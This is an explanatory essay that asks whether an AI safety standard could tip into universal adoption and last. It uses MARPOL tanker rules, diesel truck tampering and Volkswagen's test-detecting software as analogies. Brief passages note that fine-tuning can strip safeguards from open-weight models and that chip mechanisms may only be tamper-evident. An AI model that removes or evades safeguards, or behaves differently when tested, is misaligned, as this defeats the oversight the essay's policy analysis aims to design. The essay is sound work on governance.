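# Can an AI Safety Standard Last When Software Can Be Copied and Changed?

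## What is a technology standard that tips, and why might AI break the pattern?

A technology standard requires a product to contain a given feature or to be built in a given way, as seat belt rules do for cars. A limit on use, such as a speed limit, restricts what the owner may do with the product. Some technology standards have spread to nearly every country although no world authority could impose them. The usual example is the equipment that international rules require on oil tankers. Economists explain such cases by a network effect, in which each adopter gains more from a standard as others adopt it. Once enough parties have adopted it, the rest find it in their own interest to follow. This shift is called tipping, and the number of adopters at which it begins is the critical mass.

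Governments and researchers have begun to ask whether a safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) could spread in the same way. This would be attractive because a rule that states want to follow needs little policing. But much of an AI system is software, which people can easily copy and change. A company might adopt a safety feature and later remove it, or someone else might remove it from a copy. Whether a standard could survive such changes, and whether it would have to be built into hardware to do so, depends first on why the tanker standard could tip.

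### Why an equipment rule can tip

The argument comes from Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2005, first published in 2003), he starts by assuming that states usually care only about their own interests. Simply telling them what to do in a treaty will therefore change little. The treaty has to make it in their interest to act differently.

Chapter 9 applies this to oil tankers. A tanker that has delivered its oil needs ballast, or added weight, to stay steady on the way back. Crews used to pump sea water into tanks that still held some oil, and when they flushed out the water, the oil went with it. Governments could limit how much oil a ship may discharge or require ships that keep oil and ballast water apart.

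Under a limit on what ships may discharge at sea, each state bears the whole cost of making its own ships comply, while the cleaner sea benefits everyone, including states that did nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Each party does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, so nobody contributes, although all would gain if all did.

The equipment rule, which governments wrote into the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), changes the incentives. *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) describes how a port state can protect its coast by refusing entry to tankers that lack the feature. Owners lose business if their ships cannot enter many ports, so the equipment is worth more to them with each port that joins. Once most of the fleet has the new design, a port state gives up little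 trade by turning old ships away. The port acts as a gatekeeper, a party that can check for the feature and refuse access.

Requiring equipment costs more than limiting discharges, and the equipment takes up cargo space. But an inspector can check it easily, and Barrett and Dannenberg report that virtually all tankers now comply. They concede that nobody knows what would have happened under the other approach, so their reading of the case is an interpretation. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, write only that economists have "alleged" a role for network effects in such treaties.

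Governments can create a network effect by controlling access to a market, even when the product itself has none. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bans trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the market open to non-members shrank with each new member, until holdouts had little choice but to join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. This matters for AI because a safety feature brings its adopter no obvious extra benefit when others have it too.

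### Ten states

Suppose ten states consider an equipment standard. Complying costs a state 5, and a complying state gains 1 for every other state that complies. If *k* others comply, then, complying is worth *k* − 5 and staying out is worth 0. A state complies only if at least five others do. (At exactly five it breaks even, and we can assume that it then complies.)

The only stable outcomes are that no state complies or that all ten do. If nobody complies, a lone complier would lose 5 and gain nothing. If all ten comply, each gains 9 and gives up 5, so leaving would forfeit a net gain of 4. With three states complying, each has only two other compliers, loses 3, and does better to leave. With seven complying, each of the three outsiders can gain 2 by joining. The critical mass is five. At that point a sixth state is willing to join, but each of the five has only four other compliers and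 loses 1 until the sixth does.

The same ten states now face a discharge limit. Complying still costs a state 5, but because they share the sea, each state that complies gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1.

| Other states that comply | Equipment standard: comply | Equipment standard: stay out | Discharge limit: comply | Discharge limit: stay out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
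| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

A state is always 4 better off staying out of the discharge limit, so the limit collapses. If all ten states complied, though, each would get 5, compared with 4 under the equipment standard, so the equipment standard is second best but can last.

States that stay out of a standard still benefit from a cleaner sea, and a state with no AI safety rules would still benefit from its rivals' caution. The example leaves this out, which makes the standard look more stable than it would be. Barrett and Dannenberg's model includes a term for this benefit, *a*, which is what an outsider gains from each state that complies. In the ten-state example, it raises the number of other states that must comply before a state will join from 5 to 5/(1 − *a*). At *a* = 0.25, that number is seven. Once *a* passes 4/9, even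 nine are too few, so compliance by all ten is no longer stable and the equipment standard fails for the same reason as the discharge limit. In practice, gatekeepers keep *a* low by making sure that outsiders lose something.

The example also ignores differences in states' influence. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2012) describes a "tipping set", a group whose switch leads all the others to switch. Such a group may be small if it contains the right members. A few large ports could matter more to a tanker owner than dozens of small ones.

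People may not choose a tipping game even when it offers a good outcome. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 300 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of five. In the main version, the groups voted four times on whether to play a prisoners' dilemma or a tipping game, and played five rounds after each vote. When the tipping game could pay as much as full cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma (10 tokens a round), every group had moved to it by the second vote. When it could pay at most 8, all 20 groups began with the prisoners' dilemma and ten never left it, even though contributions in the prisoners' dilemma fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last. The groups that voted for the tipping game reached full contribution.

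The vote itself seems to have helped, since players learned from it what the others intended. When the experimenters made groups play each game once before any vote, five of 20 failed to coordinate in the tipping game, and none of those five chose that game afterwards. Students playing for ten cents a token are very different from governments, so the percentages should not be applied to governments. The reluctance to settle for second best and the damage from one failed attempt probably do apply.

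One remedy is to spare early movers the risk. Barrett's *Getting to Zero*, a set of slides on climate technology, sketches a treaty in three stages. States first decide whether to join. The members then decide together whether to switch, and they switch only if there are enough of them to reach the critical mass. Outsiders decide last, when it is in their interest to follow. In the ten-state case, nobody would spend anything until enough states had signed.

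### When adoption takes years

Barrett's treaty assumes that states can switch at about the same time. Narita and Wagner drop that assumption in extending Barrett's 2006 model, in which countries choose between a conventional way of cutting pollution and a new technology whose running cost falls as more countries use it. In their simplest version, some countries, the frontrunners, can adopt the new technology immediately, and the rest, the followers, can adopt it only in the next period.

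Suppose four of the ten states are frontrunners, adopting costs 5 in each period, and states value next period's gains at 90 per cent of today's. In the first period, each frontrunner gains 3 from the other three adopters, for a net loss of 2. If the six followers then join, each frontrunner gains 4 in the second period, worth 3.6 today, and ends up 1.6 ahead. If none join, each frontrunner ends up 3.8 behind. Joining is also risky for the followers, because a follower who joins the four frontrunners alone loses 1. Whether the frontrunners adopt therefore depends on what they expect the followers to do, and the followers will not adopt unless the frontrunners already have. Widespread adoption and failure are both consistent with every state acting sensibly.

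Narita and Wagner then let every country switch at any time, in either direction, at a cost that rises when many switch together. Their model still has a tipping point. If a lone adopter faces a running cost of *c*, and the new technology's advantage over the old before running costs is *v*, the tipping point is a share of 1 − *v*/*c* of all countries. For example, if *v* is 40 per cent of *c*, 60 per cent of countries must adopt the new technology before it becomes worthwhile.

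In a one-off game, getting past that share would decide the outcome. Over time, it is certain to do so only if δ² ≥ 4*c*/*F*, where δ is the rate at which countries discount the future and *F* measures how steeply the cost of switching climbs. If the inequality fails, then for a range of starting shares around the tipping point, either every country or none could end up adopting, depending on what countries expect. Patience, a strong network effect and cheap switching all make the outcome less certain. The condition is hard to meet because, at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, *F* would have to be 1,600 times *c*. If 5 per cent of all countries switched in one year, each would pay 80 times the yearly running cost of a lone adopter. Unless switching is extremely expensive, expectations could therefore decide the outcome for patient governments near the tipping point.

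Narita and Wagner offer two remedies. Governments can announce long-term goals, even non-binding ones, so that each expects the others to reach them eventually. They can also prefer a technology with a high switching cost over a more efficient one, because that cost locks in the frontrunners and reassures the followers. The second remedy fits software poorly, because software is easy to install and remove.

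### Adoption and staying in place

Discussions of tipping often conflate whether states will adopt a standard with whether the feature it requires will still be there, and still work, some years later. Barrett's 2008 article separates the corresponding questions for climate treaties, which must attract participants and make them comply, while also requiring real change. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above the limit it had accepted. The earlier Framework Convention on Climate Change has almost universal membership and perfect compliance because it does not require anyone to cut emissions.

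Tipping answers the first question, but it answers the second only if a state that removes the feature also loses the gains from adoption. In the ten-state example, suppose one state removes the feature after all ten have adopted, recovers 3 of the 5 it spent, and still passes as compliant. It still gains 9 from the other nine states, but its net cost falls to 2, so it ends up with 7 instead of 4. Every other state has the same incentive, whatever the rest do. All ten could end up listed as adopters, with access to one another's ports, but without a clean sea. With tankers, the check that leads states to adopt the feature also catches its removal, because the ship has to enter port again on its next voyage.

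Open removal works differently, and Narita and Wagner's model covers it. Countries in the model can abandon the new technology, and the fear that others are about to do so gives each a reason to leave early. The cost of switching back slows this rush. The model assumes that this cost equals the cost of adopting, but a safety feature in software may take months of work to add and very little to remove. Neither the model nor Barrett's theory deals with secret removal, so neither is enough on its own to predict how an AI standard would fare.

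### What an AI system consists of

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training a model means running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights step by step to improve its output. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer a request. Both take compute, the processing capacity of specialised AI chips. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of these chips in large data centres, often for months, while a single copy of the finished model runs on far fewer.

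An AI model's weights are stored as a file. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. A closed-model developer keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests. An open-weight developer publishes the file, so anyone with suitable machines can run and alter the model without asking the developer or telling anyone.

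Developers add safeguards meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously. They build some of these into the weights through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training after the main one, using a smaller set of examples in which the model refuses dangerous requests. People also use fine-tuning for many harmless purposes, such as adapting a general model to legal or medical work. Other safeguards run alongside the model, such as a separate program that screens requests and answers. A developer can keep such a filter running on its own servers, but a user who runs published weights at home can leave it out. Anyone who has the weights can also use fine-tuning to weaken a safeguard built into them, as researchers have done in experiments.

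A third place for a safety feature is the chip. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to an AI chip that reports or limits where or how the chip is used. Its value depends on its tamper resistance, or how hard it is to disable. Some designs are only tamper-evident, meaning that an attempt to disable the function leaves traces but may well succeed.

A tanker has to enter a harbour to earn money, and somebody can inspect it there, but an altered copy of a published model can do everything its user wants on a machine that no gatekeeper ever sees. A closed model runs on the developer's own servers, which serve as a kind of port as long as the developer keeps the safeguards running and nobody steals the weights. The question therefore needs separate answers for closed models, open-weight models and chips, because removing a safeguard means something different for each.

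### The claim

The case for putting an AI safety standard into hardware runs as follows:

1. A feature in a physical product is hard to remove.
2. A feature in software is easy to remove.
3. Once somebody has removed the feature, the standard has lost its effect.
4. Therefore an AI safety standard can last only if it sits in hardware.

Evidence on the first premise comes from ships, cars and chips. Tankers are the favourable case, because their equipment is expensive and they are inspected often. Cars are a harder test, because owners keep them at home and may see an inspector once a year or never. For chips, the important questions are how successfully researchers have tampered with hardware designed to resist it, and whether the function that matters is physical or depends on software inside the chip.

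Two bodies of evidence bear on the second premise. First, some standards for internet traffic have become nearly universal even though anyone can rewrite the programs that carry it, so the reasons people leave such features in place are relevant here. Second, in experiments, researchers have built safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning into open-weight models, and others have tried to remove them.

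The third premise depends on how harm adds up. Oil pollution grows roughly in proportion to the number of ships that pollute, so a standard that two per cent of owners evade still prevents most of the pollution it targets. But one person can remove the safeguard from an AI model, and thousands can then download the altered copy. How much this weakens a standard that the leading developers follow depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and on what people can do with the altered copies that they could not do otherwise.

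Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on two more assumptions. The first is that nothing outside the chip could serve as the port, but a government might supervise the data centres where companies train and run large models, or the firms that rent out compute. The second is that states would adopt the hardware standard, so the calculation in the ten-state example applies again. A state that suspects a rival of hiding controls in the chips may put the cost of adopting well above 5.

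## Why did equipment rules for oil tankers hold when discharge limits did not?

MARPOL contains both equipment rules and discharge limits. They applied to the same countries in the same years, so differences between countries or periods cannot explain why owners obeyed the equipment rules better. In *Regime design matters*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1994) used this overlap to compare the two and found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule, even though it cost more.

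Compliance with the equipment rule is much easier to measure than compliance with the discharge limits. A ship's plans and certificates show whether it has the required tanks. Nobody watches most voyages, so any compliance figure for the discharge limits is an estimate.

### How the oil got into the sea

Early tankers mostly carried light refined oils, which evaporate quickly and which people did not consider polluting. Crews rinsed the tanks with water, dumped the rinsings at sea and used the same tanks for ballast. According to the US National Academies, separate ballast tanks were virtually unheard of until after the Second World War, apart from small ones at the ends of the ship.

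Crude oil made flushing tanks into the sea far more harmful, because it clings to their sides and bottoms. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the residue at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average tanker's voyage. Captains flushed it out with the ballast water because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. Tankers released at least a million tons a year this way, about twice as much as accidents did and roughly a quarter of all oil pollution.

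Governments first tried discharge limits alone. A 1954 convention, MARPOL's predecessor, banned oily discharges within 50 nautical miles of the coast and left tanker crews largely free elsewhere. A state that suspected a breach had to refer it to the flag state, the country where the ship was registered (Szepes 2013, *MARPOL 73/78*). Flag states were generally reluctant to prosecute, and other states could see little of what ships did at sea.

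Oil companies led by Shell hoped to prevent further regulation with a practice called load on top. The crew lets the oily water stand during the return voyage until the oil floats to the top, drains the water from underneath, and loads the next cargo on top of the remaining oil. A 1969 amendment required the practice and changed the discharge limits but left enforcement unchanged. The amended *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil* (1954) already limited discharges to 60 litres a mile and capped the total for each ballast voyage, so these limits were in place before the equipment rule.

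In March 1967, the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground near the Isles of Scilly and spilled 120,000 tons of crude oil. Better ballast practice would not have prevented the accident, but the spill drew public attention to oil at sea, and the United States began to press for stronger rules. In 1973, a conference of 71 states adopted MARPOL. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least 15 states that together held at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It missed that threshold for several years, and governments had to modify it through a 1978 protocol before it came into force in October 1983.

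### What the treaty required

Mitchell's case study describes three discharge limits and an equipment requirement. These rules differ in who can detect a breach and what that party can do about it.

| Rule | Who can detect a breach | Who can act on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 50 miles of the coast and in specially protected areas, a tanker may discharge only "clean ballast", which leaves no visible trace of oil | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the state that detects the breach |
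| Elsewhere, a tanker may discharge at most 60 litres of oil a mile | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the flag state |
| On any ballast voyage, a tanker may discharge at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity | Inspectors in oil-exporting states | Courts of the state that detects the breach or of the flag state |
| A large tanker must have segregated ballast tanks, crude oil washing or both, depending on when the yard built it | Inspectors during construction and in any port | Courts of the state that detects the breach, which may also detain the ship |

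The cap on each voyage is the strictest of the three limits. Under it, a tanker with a capacity of 100,000 tons may release less than 7 tons of oil, about one-sixtieth of the 400 tons that cling to its tanks. Without the cap, the same ship could legally release about 260 tons by discharging 60 litres a mile for 5,000 miles. Mitchell judges that full compliance with the limits would essentially eliminate oil pollution from tankers, so the limits were strict enough as written.

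Inspectors can check compliance with the discharge cap at the loading port. A tanker that has kept its residue on board arrives with oily tanks, so an inspector who finds clean ones can safely assume that the crew washed the oil into the sea. Nobody has to catch the ship discharging oil, but the check works only if someone at the loading port inspects the tanks.

Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water, so it never touches oil and the crew can safely pump it overboard. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil. The washings go ashore with the rest of the cargo, leaving much less residue on board. MARPOL required large tankers built before 1980 to have one or the other. Those built between 1980 and 1982 needed segregated tanks, and those built after 1982 needed both.

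Most shipping states objected to the equipment rule because they thought discharge limits could give the same protection for less money. They accepted it largely to avoid a US proposal for double hulls, which would have cost more. According to Mitchell's case study, segregated tanks cost about $5 million a tanker, plus $1,500 a voyage, and gave the owner no economic benefit. Careful operation could save $17,000 a voyage in oil that would otherwise be lost.

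Suppose a tanker makes ten ballast voyages a year for 20 years. Spread over those 200 voyages, the segregated tanks cost $26,500 a voyage, while careful operation earns $17,000. The difference is $43,500 a voyage, or $8.7 million over the ship's life, before interest.

Tankers needed a limit even though careful operation saved so much money. In his 1994 article, Mitchell writes that both rules left strong economic incentives for violation. The most likely explanation is that the savings often went to someone other than the person doing the work. Oil companies owned much of the cargo, and they supported the 1/15,000 cap because it forced independent tanker owners to save oil that they would otherwise have dumped. An independent owner carrying someone else's oil had to separate it from the water and may have received little of the $17,000.

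### From the shipyard to the port

Mitchell gives four reasons the equipment rule succeeded. It made violations easier to see, it carried penalties that owners took seriously, it cost governments less because they could build on existing institutions, and it prevented violations instead of merely deterring them.

Equipment rules can be enforced while a ship is being built, but a captain can break discharge limits on every ballast voyage, far from land and possibly at night. In the example above, that makes 200 opportunities over the life of the ship. An owner who wants to avoid fitting segregated tanks has to do so when ordering the ship, with the yard's cooperation and in view of whoever inspects the construction. There are also fewer places to check, because large tankers come from relatively few yards, which work for many owners. A companion article, *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (Mitchell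 1994), concludes that the equipment rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations and deterring the rest".

The finished ship then needs a certificate. A U.S. Coast Guard circular requires American oil tankers of 150 gross tons and above to carry an International Oil Pollution Prevention certificate if they sail to ports of other MARPOL members. Surveyors check periodically that a ship still meets the treaty's standards. Governments could build on an existing system. Private classification societies already inspected ships during and after construction, and insurers and charterers relied on their certificates before covering or hiring a ship.

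The certificates were imperfect. Maritime Reporter (1992) complained that too many classification societies were competing harshly, so a substandard tanker was likely to get a certificate from one of them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations* cites a 1993 European Commission report that criticised some flag states for failing to make ships meet international standards of construction, operation and maintenance. But missing ballast tanks are much easier to notice than worn steel or poor maintenance, so lax certification probably weakened the equipment rule less than it weakened ship safety in general.

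Port inspections provide a check on the certificates. According to RISK4SEA's *PSC Guidelines for MARPOL Annex I*, an officer inspecting a tanker should look at the cargo tanks and pump room, starting with a general impression of the tank layout. The officer can do this on any visit, whether or not the ship is carrying ballast. To enforce the discharge limit of 60 litres a mile, a patrol would have to find the ship while it was discharging, estimate the rate, and then leave the prosecution to the flag state.

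Officers should hold ships from countries outside MARPOL to the same construction and equipment standards. An owner therefore gains nothing at a member's port by registering a ship in a country that has not joined, so outsiders cannot undercut the members this way.

The power to detain a ship matters more than any fine. Under Singapore's *Prevention of Pollution of the Sea (Oil) Regulations 2006*, the owner and the captain each face a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. Even the maximum fine is tiny compared with $5 million for segregated tanks, so an owner might reasonably treat it as a cost of doing business. Detention costs the owner more each day the ship lies idle, and the port state can impose it without waiting for the flag state to act. For some broken equipment, though, the guidelines recommend that officers inform the flag state and hold the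 ship only if the fault poses an unreasonable threat to the marine environment.

Szepes credits MARPOL with the decline in oil pollution from ships. He cites estimates that ships released 2 million tons of oil in the late 1980s, soon after the treaty took effect, and 450,000 tons a year by 2007. These figures include accidents as well as routine discharges, and they do not show how much the equipment rules and the discharge limits each contributed.

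### Structure, inspection or network effect?

The tanker case doesn't support the idea that AI safety standards belong in hardware unless the equipment rule lasted because the equipment was physical. The rule could have lasted for several other reasons.

American power is one explanation. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) attributes the stronger regime to a change of leadership from the United Kingdom, which had moderate power and a mild commitment to the environment, to the United States, which had much more of both. A post-1975 U.S. Coast Guard impact statement describes American rules, based on the 1973 convention, that also covered foreign tankers sailing to or from US ports. American pressure helps explain why governments agreed to an equipment rule, but it does not by itself explain why owners obeyed that rule better than the discharge limits, since both were in the same treaty.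 The equipment rule seems to have been easier for the United States to enforce, because officials in a US port could inspect a foreign ship's tanks but could not see what it had discharged in mid-ocean.

Another explanation is commercial interest, which applies mainly to crude oil washing. Barker and Allsop of BP's shipping arm report in *Crude Oil Washing* that it became standard practice on very large tankers because it reduced the time spent washing tanks with water. It also left less oil on board and stopped sludge from building up. Governments accepted it in 1978 as an alternative to segregated tanks on existing ships, which let owners keep their full cargo capacity. Owners of older tankers could therefore comply by using a method that some operators had adopted for their own reasons. Segregated tanks on ships built from 1980 are a better test of the equipment rules, because they brought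 owners no economic benefit.

Segregated tanks are also the best evidence for the physical explanation. Once a yard has built them into a hull, converting them to carry cargo means more work on the ship, and inspectors may notice the change at the next survey. Other equipment depends more on the crew. The National Academies list another option for some tankers, dedicated clean ballast tanks, which are cargo tanks set aside for ballast. Their protection depends partly on the crew keeping oil out of them. Crude oil washing machinery does nothing unless the crew runs it. If physical form were decisive, segregated tanks should have lasted best. Comparing compliance across the three kinds of equipment would test this more directly than comparing all equipment with the discharge limits.

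Governments have since required equipment to help enforce the discharge limits. shipinspection.eu's *Under what conditions may oil or oily mixtures be discharged* gives a newer limit of 30 litres a nautical mile, and a cap of 1/30,000 of the cargo for tankers delivered after 1979. A tanker discharging oil from its cargo area must also have an oil discharge monitoring system operating. Unlike a segregated tank, a monitor helps only while it is running and somebody checks its records.

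The best evidence for the inspection explanation comes from the cap on each voyage, which also had a port check. Oil-exporting states could look for clean tanks and prosecute, but they had little reason to. Much of the oil landed on other countries' beaches, and delaying a tanker held up their own exports. The importing states that cared most about their beaches could not check compliance with the cap, because tankers arrived full of cargo and their tanks showed nothing about the previous ballast voyage. The equipment rule let those states inspect ships themselves and detain any that failed. Mitchell makes a similar point in a companion article, attributing the success to rules that took advantage of differences in what states wanted and were able to do.

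This suggests that a gatekeeper needs both the power to refuse access and a reason to refuse it. Inspectors could see the tanks only because they were part of the ship, so this does not show that inspection would have been enough without a physical feature.

The network effect is the hardest to confirm. In Barrett's account, a tanker with the equipment becomes more valuable as more ports turn away ships without it. The dates partly fit this. MARPOL required segregated tanks on ships built from 1980, but it did not come into force until October 1983. An owner who spent $5 million to fit them in 1981 may have expected enough ports to enforce the rule later. But the same orders could have come from owners who only wanted to keep access to the American market, or from yards that had already made the tanks part of their standard design.

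The treaty also set its requirements by a ship's year of construction, so segregated tanks would have spread as new ships replaced old ones even without a tipping point. A tipping point would be visible only if owners had rushed to fit the equipment, or fitted it earlier than required, once a certain share of ports had joined. An overall compliance rate cannot show whether they did.

Mitchell's comparison therefore clearly distinguishes equipment rules from discharge limits, but it cannot show which of their differences made the equipment rule work. Segregated tanks are expensive to remove, easy to inspect and useful for entering many ports, and the discharge limits lacked all three advantages to some degree. Cases that have only some of these advantages, such as a physical feature that nobody inspects or a software feature that a gatekeeper checks constantly, would be more informative.

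The tanker rules have lasted. The U.S. Coast Guard's *33 CFR Part 157* (2025) still contains requirements for segregated ballast and crude oil washing, more than 40 years after MARPOL took effect. But the system that checks ships is now under strain from the shadow fleet, the often ageing tankers that carry oil in defiance of sanctions. Lloyd's List describes regulators and insurers as unwilling arbiters of a sanctions campaign they did not design, and reports that NATO members regard these ships as an environmental catastrophe waiting to happen. Any large crude tanker in that fleet built to MARPOL's rules after 1982 was built with segregated ballast tanks. If those tanks are still in use after years of weak inspection, that is probably due more to the ship's physical structure than to the inspectors.

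## When does it pay to remove a required feature from a ship, a car or a chip?

Ships tend to keep their segregated ballast tanks because removing them would mean rebuilding part of the hull. Most required equipment is easier to remove. American truck owners have stripped emission controls from hundreds of thousands of vehicles, Volkswagen wrote software that fully ran its cars' emission controls only during tests, and cryptocurrency miners got past a limit that the chip company Nvidia had put on its graphics cards. All of these features were built into physical products, which is supposed to make them hard to remove.

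### Half a million pickup trucks

A modern diesel truck cleans its exhaust with filters and catalysts run by software in the engine's computer. The US Clean Air Act bans disabling this equipment or selling parts that defeat it. But the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) that owners had removed the equipment from more than 550,000 heavy pickups between 2009 and 2019, about 15 per cent of the 3.8 million such trucks new enough to have been built with it.

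EPA used software sales to estimate how many trucks had the hardware removed. Removing it almost always requires a program that alters the engine's computer so that the truck runs without the hardware and the warning light stays off. Sellers usually lock each copy to one vehicle, so EPA counted each sale as one truck. Its staff had sales figures for 45 of the 57 product lines they knew of. Where the figures came from a distributor, they assumed that it accounted for a quarter, half or three quarters of the product's sales, and scaled up accordingly. Without the scaling, the count falls to 352,109 trucks, or 9 per cent.

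However, the estimate leaves out the twelve product lines with no data, trucks whose owners only reprogrammed the engine, and every other kind of vehicle, so EPA refused to call it a national rate. In a later podcast, EPA (2023) cited one staff member's estimate that the true figure could be as high as 40 per cent of all diesel trucks, but acknowledged that nobody really knows.

A stripped truck emits 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide, a cause of smog and lung disease, as an intact one. Over their lifetimes, the stripped trucks will emit as much extra nitrogen oxide as 9 million additional compliant trucks would. The extra pollution per truck depends heavily on how good the removed equipment was. By EPA's figures, stripping a truck from the 2003 to 2006 model years adds as much pollution as about 0.3 of a compliant truck, while stripping one with the newest controls adds as much as about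 34. A strict standard makes the intact trucks so clean that the few without controls account for most of the remaining pollution. The standard still prevents much of the pollution, because the other 85 per cent of trucks would otherwise be just as dirty.

Owners remove the controls to save money and time on maintenance, or to get more power or better mileage. About half have removed them by the time the truck is three years old, and over 85 per cent by the time it is eight.

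### About $100 a truck

Federal enforcers mostly pursue the companies that make and sell the devices, since there are far fewer of them than truck owners. According to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, the agency concluded 172 civil cases in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, with penalties of $55.5 million, and 17 criminal cases that led to 54 months in prison in total. The civil penalties come to about $100 for each stripped pickup in the 2020 estimate, but this comparison is rough because the sales came before the penalties and the cases also covered other vehicles. The law allowed penalties of up to $4,819 per device. The Day, a Connecticut newspaper, reported that many retailers advertise the devices openly online and often escape penalties, partly because the agencies are short of resources.

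Since then the federal government has reduced enforcement. In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over the sale of defeat devices, as CBS News reported in *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. Two months earlier, President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months for disabling emission controls.

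The Justice Department argues that the Clean Air Act does not require anyone to maintain a truck's diagnostic software, so tampering with it can only be a civil offence. EPA's career lawyers disagreed in an internal memo, pointing out that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as on the day of sale. Civil cases may continue, according to *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'* (Guillén, 2026).

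The change has already reached convicted companies. In March 2026 a parts seller, Rudy's Performance Parts, won early release from probation and from its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley, the law firm that represented it. In The Independent's *DOJ ends its crackdown on drivers who remove diesel emissions controls* (2026), a former federal prosecutor, Vanessa Waldref, warns that fines alone may become "just the cost of doing business". A defence lawyer, Stewart Cables, replies that people who want tampering to be a felony should ask Congress to make it one. Civil penalties may also be weakening. EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, found that 71 per cent of the cases EPA both opened and settled in the administration's first year ended with no penalty. That figure covers all of EPA's enforcement, so the share for tampering may differ.

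A change in one country's enforcement policy affects trucks more than tankers. A tanker calls at ports in many countries, any of which can detain it. A pickup in Wyoming rarely leaves the United States, so a single memo in Washington can lower the expected penalty for every truck owner in the country.

Some trucks also have a built-in penalty for running without pollution controls. Recent diesels spray a fluid into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. If the driver lets the tank run dry or the system develops a fault, the engine's computer cuts the power. In July 2026 EPA proposed to end these power cuts, according to trade reporter Wolfe's *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* (2026). Eight environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), calling the cuts the main way of securing compliance. They calculated that if 2 per cent of heavy vehicles ran without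 the fluid, heavy vehicles would emit up to 38 per cent more nitrogen oxides between 2027 and 2055. If 20 per cent did, the increase could reach 372 per cent. The groups chose 2 and 20 per cent to illustrate the risk, and did not forecast how many drivers would stop refilling.

The power cuts may also drive some owners to remove the controls. One reason owners strip them from trucks, according to The Independent, is that a failed component can leave the vehicle barely able to move. Mackenzie Spurlock, an Alaskan garage owner who pleaded guilty to removing controls, told the New York Times that the systems often fail in freezing weather and strand drivers. An automatic penalty discourages owners from neglecting the equipment, but if the equipment is unreliable, the penalty also gives them more reason to remove the whole system.

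### The car that knew it was being tested

Volkswagen left its cars' emission controls in place but used software to make them less effective in normal driving. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed the software on about 590,000 diesel cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. The software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and ran the controls fully only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

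An inspector who looked under the bonnet would have found nothing missing. Segregated tanks work because of their layout, which a port officer can see. A catalyst protects the air only if software runs it properly, and an inspector cannot see that. The standard required physical equipment, but whether that equipment reduced pollution depended on code.

The code also spread more easily than a change to a ship's hull could. Volkswagen reportedly put the software into 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. It had been selling affected models for about six years when EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015. Within a week, EPA announced that it would start screening for such software.

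Restoring the controls was slow. Regulators approved the first fixes in January 2017, rejected one for some manual cars that September, and were still approving others in July 2018.

Volkswagen did pay heavily. In June 2016 it agreed to a partial settlement of $14.7 billion over the smaller diesel engines in roughly 499,000 American cars, or about $29,500 a car. In January 2017 it accepted a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and a further $1.5 billion in civil settlements. The comparable figure for a stripped pickup was about $100. The difference reflects who removed the required feature. Volkswagen was one company with a head office, a great deal of money and a market it wanted to stay in, while the pickups involved dozens of small firms and half a million owners.

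A huge penalty does little to deter people who do not expect to pay it. Suppose the software saved Volkswagen $300 a car. With a penalty of $29,500 a car, a 1 per cent chance of ever getting caught would have meant an expected penalty of $295, nearly the whole saving. Either the managers thought the chance was smaller or they never did the calculation.

### Separators and hulls

Ships have a similar problem with the oily water that collects in their engine rooms. An oily water separator removes the oil before the crew pumps the water overboard, but some crews have piped the waste around it. The separator stays on board, where an inspector can see it, but the oil goes into the sea.

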